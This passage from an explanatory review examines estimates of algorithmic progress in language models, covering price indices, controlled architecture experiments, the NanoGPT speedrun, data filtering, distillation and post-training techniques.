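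Chips also became about 1.3 times cheaper per unit of computing power each year. Dividing the yearly fall in open-weight prices by 1.3 leaves an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a gain of 3.22 times a year for GPQA Diamond, which implies that open-weight prices fell about 4.2 times a year (3.22 × 1.3). If closed-model prices had fallen sixfold a year, shrinking margins would account for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

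The corrections for margins and hardware are both approximate. Competition among the firms that host open-weight models may also have intensified, which would make the remainder too large. The remainder includes everything other than margins and hardware, such as software that gets more tokens per second out of the same chip, which a count of FLOP would miss. The threefold figure comes from science questions and competition mathematics because SWE-bench Verified had too few open-weight results to separate the causes.

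### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer flagship models are often larger and generate more reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The cost of matching last year's best score can fall sharply even as the cost of achieving the current best score rises.

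Rising costs therefore account for some of the progress in headline scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, GPQA Diamond scores improved at about half the overall rate. Holding cost fixed slowed progress much less in mathematics and programming. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had improved scores in both areas without directly raising the cost of running the models.

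The total cost may overstate the problem, because newer models also attempt tasks that would take a person longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing on a budget of between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a human would cost. Progress was just as fast under these limits as without them. This agrees with the weaker effect of cost on programming and suggests that the GPQA Diamond result may not extend to longer practical work.

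Token use can fall while the price per token rises, as in an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was almost three times as expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's rough range of 5 to 10.

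### A price index for the whole market

Studies that track the cheapest model at each benchmark score leave out the rest of the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead uses 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release a better one at a similar price.

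Zhu used a hedonic index, estimating how price depends on capability and then measuring how the price of a fixed capability changed from month to month. The price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

This is much slower than the 5 to 10 times in *The Price of Progress*. The two studies cover different periods, and Zhu's index averages over the whole market and counts tokens rather than completed benchmarks. But even the lowest price for a model above the January 2025 median of capability fell only about 1.6-fold a year, and the lowest price above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold. Half of the index's decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

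Zhu's audit also flagged six benchmarks whose results suggested that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. With one statistical treatment, the estimated yearly fall in price dropped from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on these distances. Ho's team measured the return to compute on Llama models and the rise in $b$ on the most capable models. If the scale exaggerates distances at the top, their estimated rate of progress is too high, even if every model is in the right order.

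It remains unclear how the price of a completed task has changed. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a per-task result that Zhu has since withdrawn. Artificial Analysis had measured the tokens used per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. In the revised paper, all 12 intervals for the per-task results are consistent with no change. One version of the index rises by 36% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise.

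Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They compared models, reasoning settings and token budgets to find the cheapest way to reach each level. Epoch AI repeated the figure in September 2026. Zhu cannot test this result because the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's record-low costs.

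### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table mixes different kinds of uncertainty. Some entries are statistical intervals, the ranges of 2–400 and 2–30,000 show how results varied across capability levels, and Ho's 2–50 is a personal judgement.

| Source | Period | What falls | Method | Times per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | Fitted formula | 3 | 1.5–64 |
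| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given capability | Fitted formula | 6 | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given capability | Least compute in each band | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given capability | Least compute at each threshold | 16 or 60 | 2–30,000 |
| Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | 2020–2025 | Training compute for a given MMLU score | One pair of models | 2–5 | — |
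| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Recent years | All training compute, with post-training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Price of a given benchmark score | Regression | 5–10 | — |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | The same, without margins and hardware | Regression, open-weight models | 3 | — |
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | Cost of a given performance | Cheapest route to each level | 13 | — |
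| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Price per token at a given capability | Hedonic index | 1.7 | 1.1–2.4 |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Price per task at a given capability | Hedonic index | No clear change | 1.8-fold fall to 4.3-fold rise |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats two of these results as confirming each other. The original version of the 2024 study found that pre-training efficiency improved about 2.7-fold a year, and the price-based gain on GPQA Diamond was 3.22-fold a year. But training and inference efficiency can change at different rates, for example when a developer trains a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. The pre-training data also end in 2023, before the price data begin in April 2024, and the price trend varied widely with the score. The two figures could therefore be this close even if training efficiency had recently improved much faster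 or slower than threefold a year.

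## Controlled experiments on architectures and training methods

Each new model differs from the last in many ways, so benchmark scores and prices can't show which change produced a gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments on the main changes in language-model design between 2012 and 2023. They tested whether the individual innovations add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate implied.

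### Removing one component at a time

One set of experiments started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. In each test, called an ablation, the researchers replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate and trained the model again. They then compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

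| Older component | Newer component | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each addition | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Standard layer normalization | Simpler formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

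Position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention alone does not use. The original transformer added fixed sine and cosine values to each token's embedding. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. An activation function lets a feed-forward block compute more than a weighted sum, and SwiGLU is a newer one.

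No single change in the table doubles efficiency, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with the older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but in their measurements the modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the older one. When they included the move from an LSTM to a transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

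Removing one component from a well-matched design can exaggerate what that component contributed. Researchers have compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine.

But part of the shortfall comes from mixing two kinds of measurement. The gains in the table come from individual training runs, while 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. On individual runs, the combined gains were 2.7 over the older-style transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. Dividing 5.9 by 2.7 gives a gain of about 2.2 from the LSTM to the older-style transformer, so the expected product is $3.55 \times 2.2$, or 7.8. The measured 5.9 is lower by a factor of only 1.3, compared with almost 3 in the original comparison.

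Three innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The total for small models is then

$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76$$

That leaves an approximately 290-fold gap from the statistical estimate. Either the statistical estimate was far too high, or some of the innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

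### LSTMs and transformers at increasing scale

To test the second explanation, they trained LSTMs, older-style transformers and modern transformers over a range of sizes. The transformers came in 12 widths and the LSTMs in 16. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a rule for the best rate at every size, so the older designs received the same tuning as the modern one. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute:

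$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of irreducible loss, which came out nearly the same for all three designs.

| Design | $A$ | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM's smaller exponent means its disadvantage grows as the target loss falls. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gap of about 77 times at the amount of compute developers used in 2017.

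The exponents of the two transformers are much closer, and a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent also scaled much like one trained with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the smaller innovations reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. Even so, the small difference of 0.004 between the two transformers' exponents, taken literally and extrapolated over the range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, would roughly double the modern design's advantage.

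### Rebuilding the gain at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues next extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. They divide the gain over a 2012-style LSTM into three factors:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The exact total gain is a factor of 3,360. Moving from an LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for model size and data accounts for a factor of 352. Switching to Chinchilla's proportions multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and the innovations with a constant gain multiply it by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the three account for 72%, 16% and 12% of the total, so the first two, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88%.

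The split between the first two factors is less certain than their product. The 3.7 comes from a calculation with the Chinchilla formula, not from training runs. If developers never followed Kaplan's rule closely, some of the 3.7 should be attributed to the transformer instead, but the product would still be about 1,300.

Commentators still quote a much larger total from the first version of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives it as 21,400. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the first version extrapolated to the 2025 compute frontier, about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Extrapolating the revised curves that far would raise the total only from 3,360 to about 8,000, so the revision also lowered the underlying estimates.

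The 88% overstates the share of progress that would have been lost without larger training runs, because the transformer already beats the LSTM by a wide margin at moderate scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 155-fold with compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. In logarithms, that is 62% of the 3,360-fold gain, so growth in compute beyond $10^{18}$ FLOP accounts for the other 38%. The loss is greater in much smaller runs. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the paper puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

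The reconstructed total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and tokenizers may explain part of the gap, since the total includes neither. Their rough values of 3 and 1.6 multiply to 4.8, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues also mention two other possible causes: errors in the extrapolated exponents and many small innovations that they did not test.

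The two totals cover different periods, though. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360 covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000 covers nine years from 2014, or about threefold a year, which would give roughly 200,000 over eleven years. The 22,000 is also imprecise, because Ho and colleagues' interval is wide. The reconstruction shows that known innovations could plausibly explain several-fold yearly progress at large scale, but matching such an uncertain number to within a factor of 6.5 only weakly confirms either study.

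### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. The LSTM extrapolation is longer. The largest LSTM used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match even the older-style transformer at the 2023 budget.

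A small change in slope has a large effect over eight orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the LSTM's measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficient $A$ fixed instead. The narrower range is fairer because the other allows curves that contradict the measured losses.

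The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than a 25% error. But in experiments on recorded speech, Droppo and Elibol found exponents that were closer together, with the LSTM's 0.85 times the transformer's. Applying that ratio to the older-style transformer's 0.089 gives an LSTM exponent of about 0.075. With the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the total would fall to roughly 300, below the bottom of the tested range. Speech may scale differently from text, so this is no reason to prefer 300, but it shows how sensitive the total is to one exponent.

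The LSTMs were also unusual. The largest had a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so token embeddings took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, and its recurrent layer had little more than a million. The slope measured for these LSTMs may therefore be a poor guide to how LSTMs with billions of parameters in their recurrent layers would scale. Gundlach and colleagues also tried LSTMs with two layers, which performed worse at every size they tested. They left out dropout, a standard LSTM technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it.

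Better tuning of the LSTMs could still narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues caution that this happened with stochastic gradient descent. Many researchers thought it was inherently worse than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for training transformers, until Srećković and colleagues showed in 2025 that it nearly matched Adam with the right settings.

The transformer's advantage might have been greater with longer passages. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a long passage.

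The total also depends on the assumption that mixture of experts saves a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought argues that this understates the role of scale. It cites the sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP from Tian and colleagues and a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000. However, both results come from designs that came after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

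The experiments did not vary the training data or include reinforcement learning, and they cover innovations only through 2023. Their evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale is much stronger than their evidence for any particular estimate of total algorithmic progress.

### A second test, on two sizes of model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only in large training runs.

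For the transformer, the Chicago team used the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier system for English to French took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, and the smaller of two transformers did about as well with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, a 23-fold gain. The larger transformer roughly matched a combination of several older models that had taken 52 times its compute. The team therefore estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain. This supports Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated 77-fold gain, because it comes from runs at the full scale of 2017. The older systems were also stronger than a plain LSTM, which would tend to make the gain smaller.

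The team then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one technique at a time to a basic version.

| Technique added | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
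| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention shares keys and values between parallel attention calculations, mainly to make a trained model cheaper to run. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. The team classes both methods as compute-dependent. Both improved with model size, but neither reached a gain of 1. A change from harmful to roughly neutral between two sizes is weak evidence that either method would be valuable at a thousand times the scale.

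The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques changed just as much, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This is probably because 50,000 steps is too short a run. The team puts full training at around 600,000 steps, and a technique that speeds up early learning will look better in a run that stops early. If the decline were a real trend that continued with size, the techniques would soon provide no gain, which is hard to believe because most large models use them.

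Some of the published numbers also conflict. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the basic version's 3.542. By the team's definition, a technique that beats the basic version's final loss must have a gain above 1, yet the reported gain is 0.96. FlashAttention's true gain in FLOP is about 1, but the measured gain on the smaller model was 1.06, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

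At the smaller size, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. The Chicago team added components to a basic design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a finished one and found a larger shortfall. How fully gains multiply may therefore depend on whether researchers add components or remove them.

Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago team, presented its results in a guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Josephson argues that the improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. A reader replied in a comment that the three largest advances on the team's list all began at tiny scale. The transformer fits that objection, since Barnett estimates that its original experiments took very little compute. The LSTM experiments also suggest that an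 innovation can be most valuable in large runs and still be visible in small ones.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of small improvements comes from a competition to train a language model as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT*, its code repository, gives the target as a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. That loss comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's small GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes. Contributors may change the architecture, optimizer and low-level code, but not the hardware, data or target. The model may use about 124 million parameters per token.

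Machines differ slightly in speed, so a new entry has to beat the old one on the same machine. One contributor reran a record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. The improved code took 86.22, so the official time fell by the difference, 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

By January 2025 the record time had fallen to 3 minutes. It stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, the last at 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or about 4.4% less time per record on average. By April there were 82 records and a 33-fold speedup, which implies a time of roughly 82 seconds.

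METR used an AI model to help sort the 77 records by the origin and depth of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6. The changes that METR rated shallow or moderate combine to a 21-fold gain out of the total 31-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One record gained 30% just by switching to a newly released attention library.

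However, the time taken to reach the target is a poor measure of an idea's later value. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models. The early records mostly applied published research, and only one of the first 20 was an invention, compared with a third of later records.

A 31-fold gain in 22 months works out at 6.5-fold a year, which is faster than the field itself progressed. Karpathy's starting point used methods close to those of 2019, and contributors quickly added what the field had learned since. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. He estimates that the FLOP needed fell about 28-fold, or 1.61-fold a year.

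He also found that almost all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Getting more FLOP per second from the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1, though Karpathy's code already included FlashAttention and other engineering improvements. Gundlach uses the falling cost of reproducing the largest GPT-2 model to estimate that such improvements had added a little over 2-fold between 2019 and 2024, but he warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. METR reports that Whitfill, in a separate analysis, also found a gain of 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year for FLOP, but put the total speedup since 2019 at 707-fold on fixed hardware, compared with Gundlach's 75-fold fall in cost. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of how inefficiently the original GPT-2 run used its chips.

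The speedrun's rate of 1.61-fold a year is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that the LSTM and transformer experiments imply at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Gundlach himself calls the match suspicious. The experimental figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the gain from adopting the transformer, which the speedrun used from the start. The two results conflict for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. The experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain over that period, while the speedrun's rate gives 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks work only at one size or on this one test, and that the experiments probably left out some real innovations.

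Gundlach saw no strong sign in the speedrun of gains that grow with scale. Progress on a second track with a 350-million-parameter model looks much the same, and the techniques help a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly less than the small one. The rules make this result likely, since a change that helps only in large runs would never set a record in a two-minute run. The speedrun is good evidence that many small gains exist at a fixed scale, but it can't show how common it is for gains to grow with scale.

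### What another 1% costs

Because the speedrun has a fixed target and a public history, METR was able to estimate how much work each improvement takes in a July 2026 study. Two leading contributors, who together hold 25 of the 82 records, described six of these records in detail. The six took about 142 hours of work in total and improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. For the six records, its estimates were lower than the hours contributors remembered, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. The corrected estimate is about 16 hours for each 1% improvement since January 2025, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. By the same estimate, earlier records cost only about $200 for each 1%, because other researchers had already done most of the work.

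At 16 hours for each 1%, doubling the training speed takes about 1,100 hours of work, or around $170,000. METR found little sign that this cost was rising, even as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. It describes the result with a standard model of research:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is efficiency, $\dot{A}/A$ is its proportional growth rate, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If doubling $A$ doesn't change the research effort needed for the next 1% improvement, $\beta$ is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

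The evidence for a steady cost is also weak. It rests mainly on the AI model's estimates, which showed no relation to how much time a record saved or when it was set, and which matched the contributors' own figures poorly. The dollar cost is probably too low, because it leaves out people who tried and never set a record, and the research behind ideas taken from papers. METR also did not count about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Including that time would more than double the effort behind his 18 records, assuming the average of 24 hours per record.

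The two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is plausible when a full test takes two minutes. But METR notes that it may take millions of dollars of training to see how valuable a pre-training method is for a leading model.

METR then gave AI agents the same task, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. After METR rechecked the results, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had gained nothing. At the estimated human rate, the 1.5% gain would have cost about $3,750 in labour. The speedrun's maintainer judged that 50–60% of the two newer models' speedup came from changes worth keeping and described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs".

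## Evidence on data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Controlled experiments on architecture held the training text fixed and left out reinforcement learning, although developers have changed both a great deal. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that come from better data. One of his examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Nobody has released a GPT-4-sized model trained on text of GPT-3's quality, so comparing published models can't show how much the text contributed.

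The distinction matters for forecasting because other developers can copy a better method, but someone has to pay for expert-written data in each new field, and extra compute requires more chips.

### Filtering and mixing web text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the readable text, delete duplicates and filter out pages that seem unhelpful. They may then mix in other sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia, in chosen proportions. Some also add synthetic text, meaning text written by a language model.

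*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which researchers change only the training text. Model size, training code and settings are fixed at each of five compute scales, from $2 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The team built its own collection, DCLM-Baseline, from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The key step was to score each page with a simple classifier by its resemblance to a set of good examples and keep the top 10%.

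The scores below come from models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Each score is an average across 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Filtered, with Wikipedia as the good examples | 35.7 |
| Filtered, with instructions and popular forum answers as the good examples | 41.0 |

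Longer training gives a rough way to convert these scores into compute. Doubling the number of training tokens raised the score by 4.8 points on DCLM-Baseline and by 3.2 on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection. At those rates, the four older collections in the table are within a factor of 2 of one another in compute, and the best filter reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.7 to 4.4 compared with C4.

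The larger headline claim is that a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, and extra tokens do little for such a small model. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that Llama 3 8B would have only a slightly lower loss if both models had used equally good text. A developer who balanced model size and data could get the same reduction with about 2.6 times the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, so the better text probably reduced the compute needed by a factor closer to 3 than to 7. That agrees with the rough figure of up to 3 that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies.

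The gain also depends on the test. Compared with Llama 2 7B, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline with a seventh of the compute scored 5 points higher on MMLU, about the same on the 22 tasks and 2.3 points lower on all 53. Copied test questions don't seem to explain the MMLU result, because removing overlapping passages from the training text did not lower the score. However, the filter favoured pages that resemble answers to questions, and much of the evaluation is question answering.

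Gains from filtering and mixing data aren't additive. Mixing in Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of these recipes and collections at budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, searching for the best model size each time. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

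At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

The gains are 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold for models. Changing both together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44-fold, so the savings in compute overlap a good deal. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget.

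Patel and Han suspect that their numbers understate the importance of model research. Much of that research went into making large runs possible, through stable normalization, mixture of experts and FlashAttention, and an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP is too small to show much of the benefit. They also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Strict filtering reduces the supply of data too. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Llama 3's would go through it about four times.

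DataComp-LM offers some evidence that data-selection methods rank similarly at larger scale. Across ten methods, results at $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP had a correlation of 0.84 with results at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. This supports using small runs to choose data, but the size of a method's advantage may change with scale even if the ranking doesn't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error.

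One reader objected that the experiment should have used perplexity, the usual way to compare pre-trained models. Patel and Han had avoided measuring it on a fixed text because each model was trained on different text, and the comparison would favour models whose training data resembled the test. Their ten tests have a similar bias, since they use ordinary English prose. That is probably why training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText.

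The 12-fold gain on the OLMES benchmarks can't simply explain a gap in the 2024 estimate of 3 times a year from Ho and colleagues, which used perplexity on fixed text collections. Training text selected for its usefulness in answering questions may do little to lower the loss on Wikipedia articles. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of Gundlach's study noted that it also measured efficiency by loss, and that they do not claim data accounts for whatever their experiments left unexplained.

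Patel and Han also left out synthetic text, new human-written data and reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that better selection of public web text helped more than better model recipes on simple tests at small scale. It is much weaker evidence about the sources of recent frontier progress.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

DistilBERT, an early "student" model distilled from its "teacher", Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. It looks about 33 times as efficient as BERT if one counts only DistilBERT's own training run.

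But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took about 103% of BERT's compute. If a developer trained ten such students from one teacher and divided the teacher's compute among them, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute, a saving of about 8-fold. The 33-fold figure applies only to a developer who doesn't have to train the teacher.

Synthetic text can hide even more compute. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6:

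$$\text{writing the text: } 2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} = 4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

$$\text{training the student: } 6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

In this invented case, the teacher uses nearly seven times as much compute to write the student's training text as the student uses in training. Counting only the student's training compute leaves that out, along with the compute used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists distillation and synthetic data as extra sources of compute that may distort its estimates for this reason.

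DistilBERT also shows why distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them lead, since it performed slightly worse than its teacher. A frontier developer can get around this limit by letting its best model work on a problem for longer, checking the answers and training the model on the correct ones. The teacher is then the same model with more compute per answer. Davidson and colleagues describe an early case in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked them, and the models trained on the ones that passed.

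In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) proposes that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall in inference cost that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices. A reader replied that inventing distillation should give a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so a 40-billion-parameter student of a new flagship model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an old one. The cost of reaching a given score would then keep falling as long as the flagships improved. On this account, much of the efficiency gain in small models depends on continued spending on large ones.

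Distillation probably doesn't explain every estimate of fast progress. *Rosetta Stone* found nearly the same rate with and without the models it had identified as distilled. But developers disclose little about their training text, so some of the remaining models may also have learned from synthetic data.

### Techniques applied after pre-training

Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques from before reasoning models. They used published results rather than new experiments, and often looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it, so many of their estimated gains are lower bounds. Most techniques improved performance on at least one benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 5-fold would, and several as much as increasing it more than 20-fold.

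| Technique | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
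| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that plans and retries | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

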